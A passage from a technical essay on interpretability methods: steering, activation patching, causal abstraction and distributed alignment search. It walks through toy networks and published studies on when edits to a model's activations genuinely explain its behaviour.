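This is good evidence that readable information need not control a behaviour, but weaker evidence that the model ignores whether losses are realized. When the model had to label each situation as paper or realized, steering towards "realized" raised the share of "realized" labels only from 14% to 20%, so the edit may be a poor way to change the concept. Patching in the projection from the matching prompt would also be a better test of mediation, because it would use a difference that the prompts themselves produce.

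Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, offer a more general account of why some directions have little influence. For a small step along v, they show that the change in the probability of words expressing a concept is approximately a product:

σₚ(Jv) · σₚ(r) · corrₚ(r, Jv)

Jv is the change in the output scores that the step produces, and r marks the words that express the concept. The standard deviations σ and the correlation weight each word by its current probability p. The three factors are:

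- **Capacity:** how much the step changes the output at all.
- **Responsiveness:** whether the context leaves room for the concept. It is low when the relevant words have almost no chance of appearing, or are already almost certain to.
- **Alignment:** whether the change favours the concept's words over others.

Across four models and 50 concepts, steering had 84% less effect when capacity was low and 95% less when responsiveness was low. When alignment was low, steering could suppress the concept it was supposed to promote. Capacity was typically concentrated in the equivalent of 23 to 47 directions out of several thousand, and these directions changed with the context.

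In one example, the prompt describes a blue box A and a green box B, then asks for the colour of box A. The final token had more than three times the capacity of earlier ones, but pushing towards "green" had 3.2 times more effect at the earlier word "green", where alignment was 0.88, than at the final token, where it was 0.14.

Shafran and Geva also trained probes that could use only high-capacity directions. These steered 17% to 118% better than ordinary probes, depending on the model, although their median accuracy in detecting concepts was slightly lower, at 90.4% compared with 93.8%. Ordinary probes therefore seem to rely partly on information that later layers hardly use.

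But a direction can have high capacity without being a mediator. Capacity, like steering, shows how the output would respond if the activation moved, not whether the prompt moves it. In the three-number network, a2 has twice the capacity of a1. Requiring the probe to detect the concept as well would rule out a2 alone, but the result could still be the mixed direction, which also detects the concept and has more capacity than a1 or a2.

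### Changing a behaviour without its usual cause

Opponents of the mediator view say it demands too much. Aspirin relieves headaches even though a lack of aspirin doesn't cause them, and a doctor who knows how aspirin works can explain why a patient's headache went away. Similarly, an explanation of how to change a model's behaviour need not cite what usually causes that behaviour. The mediator view can allow this, because it is only about ordinary behaviour.

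Mueller and colleagues make a similar allowance for model editing. They consider faithfulness to the model important in an explanation, but say that for an edit it is "trivially satisfied" if the behaviour changes. They also cite Peter Hase and colleagues, who found that the best place to edit a behaviour is not always where causal methods locate it.

The opposite objection is that the view leaves out variables that matter to ordinary behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda compare "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of". Any component that encodes that the answer should be a country has the same value on both prompts, so its indirect effect is zero, although the model may need it to answer either one.

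But a component can mediate one contrast and not another, and a prompt that asks for a leader's age instead would probably reveal the missing mediator. No ordinary pair of prompts would reveal a2 as a mediator, because a2 is 0 on all ordinary prompts.

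## The view that an edit explains only as a test of an algorithm

On the most demanding view, we explain a behaviour by stating the algorithm that the network follows. A successful edit can be evidence that some part of the network implements one of the algorithm's variables, but on this view it is not itself an explanation. We can find a mediator without knowing what it does. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and patching one component changes the answer. That component may hold the first number, a running total or the final answer, and it would be a mediator in each case.

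### Swapping an intermediate sum

Suppose a researcher thinks that the network computes (a + b) + c in two steps:

1. S = a + b
2. answer = S + c

The researcher also thinks that certain activations hold S. Given 2, 3 and 4, the network answers 9. Given 6, 1 and 5, it answers 12. The researcher copies the suspected activations from the second run into the first. If they hold S, then S changes from 5 to 7 while c stays at 4, so the network should answer 11. That is not the answer to either problem, and other hypotheses lead to other numbers:

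| What the activations hold | Answer after the swap | Answer after adding 4 instead |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | 11 | 13 |
| b + c | 8 | 13 |
| The finished answer | 12 | 13 |
| Nothing the answer depends on | 9 | 9 |

The last column is the equivalent of steering. It shows that the activations matter, but it cannot separate the first three hypotheses.

### Causal abstraction

The general theory behind this test is causal abstraction, which *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes as a common language for interpretability. Researchers have also used it to study weather patterns and human brains. A simple high-level model, such as the two-step sum, is a causal abstraction of a network if interventions on the model match interventions on the network. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, write the condition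 as

τ(L_i(x)) = H_τ(i)(τ(x))

L is the network, H is the algorithm, x is an input and i is an edit. The function τ translates the network's activations into values of the algorithm's variables. The equation means that editing the network and then translating the result gives the same outcome as translating first and then intervening on the algorithm.

An *interchange intervention* sets a variable to the value it would have on a different input. In a network, this is activation patching. To test an algorithm, the researcher makes the same swap in the network and the algorithm and compares their outputs. *Interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the share of swaps for which the outputs agree.

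For the three-number network, the obvious algorithm has one intermediate variable, the language of the prompt, which determines the language of the reply. If we match this variable with a1, every swap produces the same reply language as the algorithm, so IIA is 100%. If we match it with a2, swapping doesn't change the reply, which is correct only when both prompts are in the same language. With equal numbers of Spanish and English prompts, IIA is then 50%. But the mixed direction (1, 2, 0)/√5 also scores 100%, just as it earlier appeared to carry the whole indirect effect.

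### Distributed alignment search

A variable may be spread over many neurons, so swapping individual neurons can miss it. In a small example from Geiger, Wu and colleagues, a network takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output "true" only if both are 1. It rotates the inputs by 20 degrees to get two hidden numbers, adds them, subtracts 1.8 and outputs "true" if the result is positive.

On the input (0, 1), the hidden numbers are −0.34 and 0.94. On (1, 1), they are 0.60 and 1.28. Copying 0.60 into the (0, 1) run gives 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which is "false". It would give "true" if the first hidden number represented the first input. But if we first rotate the hidden numbers back by 20 degrees, each one equals one of the inputs, and every swap gives the expected output.

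Distributed alignment search, or DAS, finds such a rotation automatically:

1. The researcher chooses an algorithm, one of its variables, a layer of the network, and the number of dimensions k that the variable may occupy.
2. The researcher runs the algorithm on many pairs of inputs, swaps the variable, and records the answers.
3. For each pair, a computer runs the network on both inputs and rotates the two activations in the same way. It replaces the first k numbers of one with those of the other, undoes the rotation and finishes the run.
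4. It compares the network's output with the algorithm's answer and adjusts the rotation to bring them closer. The network's weights stay fixed.
5. After many rounds, the researcher measures IIA, ideally on pairs that the search has not used.

If k is 1, the edit amounts to

h′ = h + ((h_s − h)·v)v

where h_s is the activation from the other input and v is the direction that the search found, scaled to length one. This has the same form as steering, but the other input determines the coefficient.

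Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained a small network to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. For example, it should answer "true" if both pairs match or neither does. DAS found two variables, one for whether each pair matches, with an IIA of 100%. The best score from a search over groups of neurons was 60%. An algorithm that stores the first object and does the rest in one step also solves the task perfectly, but its IIA was only about 50%, which is chance. Swaps can therefore separate algorithms that agree on every ordinary input. (These are the best of three runs, measured on the training pairs, so they are probably a little flattering.)

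A perfect IIA can still be misleading about what the edited dimensions hold. In a second experiment, a version of BERT judged whether one sentence follows from another that differs in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found a variable for whether the first word entails the second, again with an IIA of 100%. But a further search split the same dimensions into two parts that held the identities of the two words, with an IIA of 97–98%, so the network had stored the words separately rather than the relation between them. The same check on the equality network scored 51%, so that network did seem to store the relation.

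DAS might also choose the wrong direction in the three-number network. Among directions that combine a1 and a2, every one between 13 degrees on one side of a1 and 77 degrees on the other has an IIA of 100%. The search usually rewards confident answers as well as correct ones, so it would select the direction that moves the score furthest. That direction lies about 32 degrees from a1, towards a2, and swapping along it moves the score by 3.24, compared with 2 for a1 alone.

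### How Llama keeps track of who believes what

The best evidence for this approach comes from cases like the 11 above, in which a swap produces a new answer that the researchers predicted. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) reports such a case in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta.

In one story used by Prakash and colleagues, Bob fills a container with beer, and then Carla fills another with coffee. Asked what Carla believes her container holds, the model answers "coffee". They proposed that the model produces this answer in two steps. It first identifies the drink by its position, here the second, and then looks back through the story to retrieve the word at that position. They call this a lookback.

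To test this, they wrote a second story in which Carla comes first and fills her container with tea. They copied the activation at the last token of the prompt from the run on this story into the run on the original. If the activation holds the answer, the model should output "tea". If it holds only a position, which is first in the second story, the model should output "beer", the first drink in the original story.

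They repeated this at every layer on 80 pairs of stories. The model consistently output "beer" when the edit was made between layers 34 and 52, and "tea" in all 80 pairs when it was made after layer 56. The second story does not mention beer, so the copied activation could not have supplied the word. This result is much stronger evidence than steering a model towards "beer", which might only show that some vector makes the word more likely.

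Other swaps located earlier steps. The positions of characters and objects show up at their own tokens in layers 20–34, and information about which drink belongs to whom at the drink tokens in layers 33–38. Some stories state that one character can see what the other is doing. Patching in the activations of this sentence from such a story changed the model's answer from "unknown" to the right drink, but only in layers 10–23. Patching the question and answer tokens worked after layer 31. In layers 24–31, neither patch worked alone, but the two together did. Prakash and colleagues take this as a sign of another lookback, which needs matching information in both places. The stories had only two characters, so the researchers could not establish exactly what this lookback fetches.

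They also report results for two other models, Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-405B. The evidence for retrieval by position seems stronger than the evidence for a representation of belief, because the beer and tea experiment would give the same result if the model only tracked who filled what. The stories were also short and followed templates, and the experiments used only stories whose questions the model answered correctly.

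### What it takes to implement an algorithm

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, ask what a physical system must do to count as running an algorithm. They start from Woodward's account of explanation and propose the principle "no computation without abstraction". A system implements an algorithm only if we can do two things:

- Redescribe the system's variables one-to-one without losing information, as a rotation does.
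- Group the new variables so that the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the result.

This allows surprising cases, such as a logic circuit they discuss. The same problem arises with sums. Suppose a network computes a + b + c in a single step and keeps a copy of c. It never computes a + b, but we can redescribe its two stored numbers, the total and c, as "total minus c" and c. The first always equals a + b. To set that value to 7 when c is 4, we set the total to 11, and the network gives the same answer as an algorithm that first adds a and b, then adds c.

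Geiger, Harding and Icard are inclined to accept that networks like this one implement (a + b) + c, because we can use the redescription to control the network in the algorithm's terms. They doubt that we can ask for more if we only want to explain one precisely defined behaviour. But they recognise that many people would disagree, and they think the choice of redescription matters when we want to predict what a system will do in new cases.

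For example, suppose neither of the two adding networks can store a number above 100. Given 60, 70 and −50, the two-step network fails because it has to store 130 before adding −50. The one-step network answers 80, so someone who thought it used the two-step algorithm would wrongly predict that it fails.

### What a lone steering vector lacks

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, set a similarly high standard. They hold that an explanation in mechanistic interpretability must be:

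- **Model-level:** it concerns the network itself, not the larger system of prompts and tools around it.
- **Ontic:** it refers to things that really exist in the network, rather than useful fictions.
- **Causal-mechanistic:** it gives a continuous chain of steps from cause to effect, with no unexplained gaps.
- **Falsifiable:** evidence could show that it is wrong.

Suppose the whole explanation of a refusal is "adding v makes the model refuse". This is an easily tested claim about the network, and the vector exists, though it may not be "the model's concept of harm". But the explanation fails the third test because it leaves out how an ordinary harmful prompt would move the activation along v and how later layers turn that movement into a refusal.

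It would also lack what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call explanatory faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. To be explanatorily faithful, it must also match the model's intermediate activations at each layer. A steering vector alone implies nothing about the model's intermediate activations in an unedited run.

Taken literally, the ban on gaps is too strict. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's own example of a good explanation is that a metal rod expands when heated because its atoms vibrate more, which increases the average spacing between them, but this doesn't explain why stronger vibration increases the spacing. The lookback study has gaps too. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the right precision depends on our purpose, and that a rougher explanation may be enough for someone who only wants to monitor or steer a model. It therefore makes more sense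 to treat a missing step as a limit on what an explanation covers than as a reason to reject it.

### Matching any algorithm to almost any network

The most serious objection is that causal abstraction may be too easy to achieve. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if we allow any one-to-one redescription of a network's activations, however complicated, then any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that meets five assumptions:

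- We can list the possible inputs one by one, as we can with texts.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
- At every layer, for each possible output, some activation would produce it.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The result covers swaps whose values come from other inputs, the kind researchers normally use. Sutter and colleagues consider the assumptions reasonable but note that the second and third can fail in some settings.

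Roughly, the proof works because the redescription can perform the algorithm's computation itself. For example, a network might compute a + (b + c). Each input produces a different activation, so we can build a map that identifies the input, calculates a + b and labels the activation with the result. When a swap should produce 11, the map can select an activation that makes the network output 11, because one always exists. All the swaps then succeed, although the network never computes a + b. This resembles Franklin-Hall's variables problem, which also arises from letting anything count as a variable.

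Sutter and colleagues also tested whether a computer could find such maps. They replaced the rotation in DAS with a trainable non-linear network. On the equality task, the non-linear map reached an IIA of over 80% on a small network with random weights. They then tested Pythia language models on the task with John and Mary, in which a model completes a sentence with the right name. The algorithm's one variable was the order of the names. Non-linear maps reached an IIA of 100% even on models with random weights, which cannot do the task. The theorem does not cover these models, because they fail its last assumption.

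A perfect IIA is therefore weak evidence unless we also know how powerful the map was. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the map need not be unique, even for a fixed algorithm and network. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that agreement under interventions does not by itself show where in the network each variable is.

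### Simpler maps and new names

One reply is to allow only simple maps, such as rotations. In the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, rotations reached near-perfect IIA only after full training. Their IIA rose roughly in step with the model's ability, as we would expect if they were detecting something the model had learned. But their IIA was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so even a rotation may itself learn part of the task.

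Researchers also need a reason to think that models store variables in a way that rotations can find. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no pretrained large language model with a variable that required a non-linear map, though small recurrent networks have such variables. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps if we have grounds to expect linear storage. If we have none, they see no principled way to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity.

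The result depends on exactly which transformations are allowed. No rotation of the total and c finds a + b in the one-step adding network, but subtraction, which is also linear, does. Allowing only rotations is still not strict enough for the three-number network, because rotations allow the mixed direction.

Another reply is to test the map on new cases. When Sutter and colleagues trained a non-linear map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, its IIA was low. The map had apparently learned something about the particular names rather than a general variable for their order. Tests on new sentences with familiar names did not reveal this, because the maps with perfect scores passed those too. A useful test must therefore change something that the algorithm treats as irrelevant.

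Geiger, Harding and Icard respond differently, suggesting that we could see the theorem as good news because its proof shows how to control any suitable network in terms of any suitable algorithm. But they concede that the required edits may be too complex to carry out, and that prediction requires stricter limits on the map. That seems right, because if the map contains the algorithm, we learn mostly about the map when the edits succeed.

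### How many swaps are enough

Even with a well-chosen map, researchers can try only a small share of the possible swaps. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats IIA as an average over a defined population of inputs and interventions, which a sample can only estimate. If the researcher fixes the number of swaps n in advance, the following is enough for a margin of error ε with confidence 1 − δ:

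n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For a margin of 5 percentage points at 95% confidence, the formula requires 738 swaps. With 80 swaps, as in the lookback study, the margin is about 15 points. But the formula is conservative. Asiaee notes that exact binomial intervals also work for results that are either right or wrong, and by that method 80 successes out of 80 put the true rate above about 95%. That bound applies only to stories like those in the sample, and only if the researchers did not use the same results to choose the layer.

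Researchers often check their results as they go and stop when the results look good, which makes the usual confidence intervals too narrow. Asiaee recommends confidence sequences, which remain valid no matter how often researchers check.

The choice of interventions can matter more than the sample size. Asiaee simplified a network that reads handwritten digits by keeping 256 of the 512 units in one layer. The best simplified version agreed with the original on 99% of tests when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but on only 69% when the chance was 50%. An IIA score is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the swaps.

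A precise estimate also doesn't show that the explanation is right. In GPT-2 Small, Asiaee tested sets of attention heads on the task with John and Mary. Restoring 13 heads recovered 97.2% of the model's normal preference for the right name, and restoring just three recovered 96.4%. Asiaee could certify that both figures were above 95%, using 357 tests for the larger set and 840 for the smaller. But the two sets give different accounts of how the model does the task. Asiaee says the method solves the problem of estimation, not that of identifying the right causal structure. The method could also certify the perfect scores that Sutter and colleagues got from models with random weights.

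## Edits that put the network in states it never reaches by itself

In the three-number network, the mixed direction (1, 2, 0)/√5 has passed probing, removal, mediation and swap tests, but it works mainly by giving a2 a value that no prompt produces. We could exclude it by requiring every edited activation to be natural, meaning the network could produce it on ordinary input without any edit. This rule would be demanding, because common methods often break it.

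### Copying part of an activation

If we copy a whole activation from another run, we get a state that the network itself produced at that site. If we copy only part of it, the result may be a state the network never produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove this with a simple example in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*. Suppose each activation for one class of inputs is a pair of numbers, and these activations fill a disc of radius r around a centre c. The activations c + (r, 0) and c + (0, r) are both on the edge of the disc. If we combine the first number of the former with the second number of the latter, we get c + (r, r). This point is √(r² + r²) = r√2, or about 1.41r, from the centre, so it lies outside the disc.

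Some patches stay inside the disc. For example, combining c + (0.6r, 0) with c + (0, 0.6r) gives a point only 0.85r from the centre. But a researcher who tries enough pairs will eventually produce a point outside it. Grant and colleagues show that, among convex shapes, only boxes with sides parallel to the axes contain every point that patching can produce. In such a box, any value of one number can occur with any values of the others, which is unlikely to be true of the numbers in a trained network.

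Grant and colleagues also tested three common methods on Llama-based models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: adding the difference between two average activations, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, and a version of distributed alignment search (DAS). They compared the edited activations with natural ones using the earth mover's distance, which is how far points must move on average to turn one set into the other. For all three methods, this distance was larger than the distance between two sets of natural activations, even though a perfect autoencoder would leave activations unchanged. They stress that this difference does not make the methods' conclusions wrong.

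### When an unnatural state is harmless

Whether an unnatural activation matters depends on the claim we want to test. In the three-number network, an impossible value of a3, the topic number, doesn't affect the language of the reply, so it is harmless when we test a claim about language, but not when we test a claim about the whole reply. Setting a1 to 3 on an English prompt is also harmless when we test the claim that a1 controls the language. No prompt gives a1 that value, but the network still produces its Spanish reply through a1, as it usually does.

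Sometimes the unnatural state is what the researcher wants to study. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026) patches in the activation a model would have if the effects of two components simply added up. Belinda Li and colleagues' beaker experiment also relied on a combination of activations that no text had produced. A ban on all unnatural states would rule out informative experiments like these.

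### How an edit can open a new pathway

Grant and colleagues call a departure from natural activations "pernicious" if it activates part of the network that is inactive on ordinary inputs. If that part happens to produce the predicted answer, the experiment confirms the researcher's hypothesis for the wrong reason.

They give an example with four input numbers and three units. Each unit outputs the following sum if it is positive, and 0 otherwise:

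- Unit 1: 0.75·x1 + 0.25·x2 + 0.5·x4 − 0.5
- Unit 2: x2 − 0.5
- Unit 3: x1 + x2 − x3 − x4

The network assigns an input to class A if the three outputs add up to more than 0, and otherwise to class B. Each class has two natural activations. The average A activation minus the average B activation is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and the researcher adds this difference to both B activations.

| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
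|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B, edited: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B, edited: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The edit turns both B activations into A. But in the first case the whole effect comes from unit 3, which is 0 on every natural activation. Unit 3 becomes active because the edit sets x4 to −0.5, while x4 is naturally only 0 or 1.

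Steering vectors built from averages don't change a2, but this example shows that they can still take a number that does vary and push it beyond its usual range.

The same edit can also have effects that most tests would miss. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third class, C, and a number for the context. After the edit, the network classifies the first B activation as A if the context number is below 0.75 and as C if it is above. Without the edit, the context number must exceed 1.25 to produce C. They therefore recommend that researchers report how far their edits depart from natural activations and test them in different contexts.

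### Training edits to stay close to natural activations

They also propose a remedy for methods that learn their edits, as DAS does. Suppose an edit should give an algorithm's variables certain values. The researcher averages natural activations that already have those values, and calls the average h_CL. Training then penalises edited activations h′ that differ from it:

penalty = ½‖h′ − h_CL‖² − ½cos(h′, h_CL)

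The cosine term rewards an activation that points in the same direction as the average. A coefficient ε sets the penalty's weight relative to the usual objective.

This would help in the three-number network, where the average for a Spanish reply on a given topic is (1, 0, a3). Copying a1 from a Spanish run into an English one gives exactly that average, whereas patching along the mixed direction misses it by about 0.89.

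In the 7-billion-parameter model, a small ε brought the edited activations closer to natural ones without reducing interchange intervention accuracy. In an artificial task with ten classes, Grant and colleagues applied the penalty only to the dimensions that affect the output. The earth mover's distance fell from 0.032 to 0.007, and the learned edits worked better on groups of classes they had not been trained on.

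The remedy penalises harmless departures from the network's natural states as well as harmful ones, and Grant and colleagues say that staying closer to those states does not guarantee that an edit avoids hidden pathways. The remedy also needs natural examples with the right combination of values. These were rare in the dataset for the larger model, so the researchers had to generate more.

### The dispute over subspace patching

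Two years earlier, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) had warned in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that patching along a direction can produce an "interpretability illusion" through a hidden pathway. Their illusory direction combines a *disconnected* part, which varies with the prompt but has no effect on later computation, with a dormant part, like a2. Patching along this direction takes the difference between prompts from the disconnected part and writes some of it into the dormant part.

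Their smallest example turns an input x into the activation (x, 0, x), then outputs twice the second number plus the third, which equals x. The first number is disconnected, the second is dormant and the third carries the input to the output. Suppose x is 1 and we patch from a run where x is 5:

| Patch | Activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third number | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
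| Direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Both patches succeed, but the last one leaves the third number at 1, and the rest of the output comes from the dormant second number.

Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small on the task with John and Mary. They used DAS to find directions that encode which name comes first. One was in the hidden activations of the layer 8 MLP, the component that transforms each position's vector separately. The other was in the main stream of activations after that layer. They measured how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name:

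| Site | Learned direction | Without its disconnected part | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 8 MLP | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Main stream | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

A reduction of over 100% means the model now prefers the wrong name on average. Makelov and colleagues conclude that the MLP direction is an illusion and the main-stream direction is faithful. They expect such illusions to be common, partly because the MLP has 3,072 hidden numbers but writes only 768 to the main stream, which leaves at least 2,304 disconnected dimensions. After replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, they found a direction with a stronger effect.

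Wu, Geiger and colleagues argue in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) that this test can reject good directions. In the small network, the third number is clearly the right direction, but they calculate that it keeps only 20% of its effect when its disconnected part is removed, while the illusory direction keeps 40%.

This result changes, however, when the remaining part is rescaled to length one, as in Makelov and colleagues' code. Both directions then keep their full effect, so the test no longer rejects the good direction, although it still can't tell the two apart in this network. This arithmetic contradicts Wu and colleagues' claim, made in a footnote, that rescaling makes the problem worse.

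Wu and colleagues also consider the experimental evidence weak. The MLP direction changed only 4.2% of the model's answers, which they see as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a 46.7% reduction is large for one component, because several components carry the same signal. In an experiment on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts. Wu and colleagues reply that such a direction may only return one particular answer.

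The two sides agree on more than the titles suggest. Makelov and colleagues accept that:

- They have no definition of the true explanation against which to call something an illusion.
- The MLP might contain two real pathways that normally cancel out, though they think this unlikely.
- The labels in their small network are artificial, because a rotation can make the illusory direction play the part of the good one.
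- DAS can find faithful directions.

Wu and colleagues accept that directions like the one in the MLP will be common, and their own experiments gave similar accuracies, about 4% in the MLP and 70% in the main stream. But they reject the word "illusion" and would treat a well-supported case as "evidence of latent causal structure".

Both sides can be right, because a dormant pathway shows what the network can do without showing how it produces its ordinary answers. The sides have also moved closer. Atticus Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, also co-wrote the conference version of the original paper, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024), and its abstract now attributes the illusions to "naïve approaches".

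### Patching along the mixed direction

The mediation test showed that patching along the mixed direction turns an English reply Spanish. Splitting that edit into its parts shows why it works. Both prompts are on the same topic, and we patch from the Spanish run into the English one:

| What we patch | Added to the English activation | Score | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | Spanish |
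| a1 alone | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | Spanish |
| a2 alone | (0, 0, 0) | −1 | English |
| Direction (1, 2, 0)/√5 | (0.2, 0.4, 0) | 1 | Spanish |
| Only the a1 part of that edit | (0.2, 0, 0) | −0.6 | English |

When we patch along the mixed direction, the difference in a1 also changes a2. The score rises by 2 points, and 1.6 of those come from a2. The change in a1 alone is too small to produce Spanish.

This differs slightly from Makelov and colleagues' illusion, because a1 is not disconnected. The mixed direction has no disconnected part, so their test of removing that part would not change it. The patch also has exactly the same effect as copying the whole activation, but it sets a2 to 0.4, which shows that the network is in a state it never reaches by itself.

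### Are small edits safer?

*Why Steering Works* (2026) assumes that small shifts keep an activation near the region the model learned to handle, while large ones push it outside that region and damage the model's abilities. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) gives a reason to believe this. On questions such as "Which day is four days after Monday?", steering in a straight line moved the model's outputs far from its natural ones, while steering along a curve fitted to its activations kept them closer.

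Suppose the activations for the seven days were equally spaced around a circle. The midpoint of a straight line between neighbouring days would be 90% of the radius from the centre, while the midpoint between days three apart would be only 22% of the radius from it. Longer straight-line edits therefore tend to take activations further from the curve.

A short edit can still go in the wrong direction. In Makelov and colleagues' small network, the good patch moves the activation by 4 and the illusory patch by only about 2.83. The illusory patch also ends up closer to the line of natural activations, at a distance of 2.45 compared with 2.83 for the good patch. But it changes a2, which never varies naturally, so even a small change to it is unnatural. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) point out in *Whose Effect Is It?* that a patch along one direction is never longer than the natural difference between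 the two activations, yet it can open a pathway that the network does not normally use.

Liu and Chen (2026) tested this on a large scale in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*. They added hidden pathways to four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, and switching them off showed which edits depended on them. They then tested whether distance from natural activations could distinguish successes that needed a hidden pathway from genuine ones.

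On a task about "he" and "she", the two nearest-neighbour measures of distance did worse than guessing at telling successes that used a hidden pathway from genuine ones. In a random pair with one of each, the hidden-pathway success was further from natural activations only 21–46% of the time, depending on the model and the pathway. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, ordinary-looking edit can be enough to activate a hidden pathway, while a genuine success often requires a larger edit.

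Learned edits also tended to use these pathways. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on the modified models, the hidden pathways supplied most of the effect in 81–100% of its successes on this task, except where they had designed the pathway to keep every neuron within its normal range. On GPT-2 Small, penalising unnatural activity in later layers cut this share from nearly all to under 5%. But when they barred DAS from the directions that carry the genuine signal, at least 92% of its remaining successes relied on hidden pathways, even with the penalty.

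### Tests for a particular edit

A researcher who suspects a hidden pathway can start by copying the whole activation at the same site. Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend this as a reference for every learned patch, because it involves no training and transfers only what the network computed. They prove that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts together move the output in the opposite direction.

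In the three-number network, copying the whole activation raises the score by 2. A search for the largest effect would choose a direction that raises it by 3.24, and comparing the two numbers would show that this effect is too large. The same comparison would miss the mixed direction, which raises the score by exactly 2. A larger effect also doesn't prove that a direction is wrong. The main-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful had an effect of 140.7%, compared with 123.6% for the whole activation.

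In six small models, Tanyel and Ayvaz found 4,630 combinations of layer and sentence region where copying the whole activation had no clear positive effect. DAS still found a direction with a significant effect in 4,300 of them. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of changing the whole prompt.

A more direct test is to hold later parts of the network within their normal ranges and see whether the edit still works. Liu and Chen do this by restricting each neuron after the edit to the values it takes in natural runs with the same answer. In the three-number network, we do the equivalent by holding a2 at 0 while patching along the mixed direction. The score then falls from 1 to −0.6, and the reply goes back to English. If we patch a1 instead, holding a2 at 0 changes nothing.

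This test worked well when the hidden pathways pushed individual neurons outside their normal ranges. It did much worse when every neuron stayed within its range and only their combination was unnatural. Comparing whole patterns of activity with natural ones helped in some models but not others, so these cases remain hard to detect.

Liu and Chen found that, in models without added pathways, at most 0.8% of successes by standard methods relied heavily on neurons outside their normal ranges. The main exception was Qwen2.5-7B, where about 30% of DAS's successes on subject–verb agreement relied heavily on such neurons when DAS was barred from the strongest natural directions.

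These low figures don't conflict with Tanyel and Ayvaz's results, because the two studies measured different things. Liu and Chen counted only edits that changed the answer, and they restricted only MLP neurons at the final token. Tanyel and Ayvaz included much weaker effects, and about three quarters of the total effect at these sites disappeared when they froze the attention weights, which control how information moves between tokens. A researcher should therefore repeat the test with those weights fixed at their values from the unedited run. If the learned edit's effect disappears but a similar effect from copying the whole activation survives, the learned edit probably works through a different pathway.

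## Changing the answer versus changing what the model computes from

Suppose a model is adding up a list of numbers. The running total is 7, the next number is 5, and the model answers 12. A researcher edits an activation, and the model now answers 15. The edit may have changed the running total to 10, so that the model computed its new answer from the edited value, or it may only have made "15" more likely. To find out, the researcher can repeat the edit but change the next number to 6. The model should now answer 16 if the edit changed the total, but still answer 15 if the edit only made "15" more likely.

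In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) use this idea to distinguish edits that supply an *answer* from edits that supply a *state*, a value the model goes on to compute from. They built a task in which they could show that an edit supplies a state, then examined whether a popular kind of steering vector does something similar.

### A running state with a hidden bit

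In their task, the model reads a starting state and a list of moves, then reports the final state. Each state has a position (00, 01, 10 or 11) and a hidden bit (0 or 1). The bit is called hidden because the position doesn't reveal it, but the model writes out both after every move.

Each move changes one digit of the position. Whether it also flips the hidden bit can depend on the position, so the order of the moves matters. The task has two versions, Q8 and D8, with different rules for flipping the bit. In one of them, T then Q takes position 00 with bit 0 to position 11 with bit 1, while Q then T leads to the same position but with bit 0.

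Shih and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to write out these running states. They then gave it a correct record up to some point and edited the layer-12 activation at the token for the current bit:

h′ = h + P(μ(s̃) − μ(s))

Here μ(s) is the average activation in the current state s, and s̃ is the same position with the opposite bit. P keeps only the part of the difference in a 16-dimensional subspace, called a register. The printed token stays the same. The edit has the same form as ordinary steering with a difference between averages.

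The rules of the task predict what should happen next. For example, at position 01 in D8, with a printed bit of 0 and an edited bit of 1:

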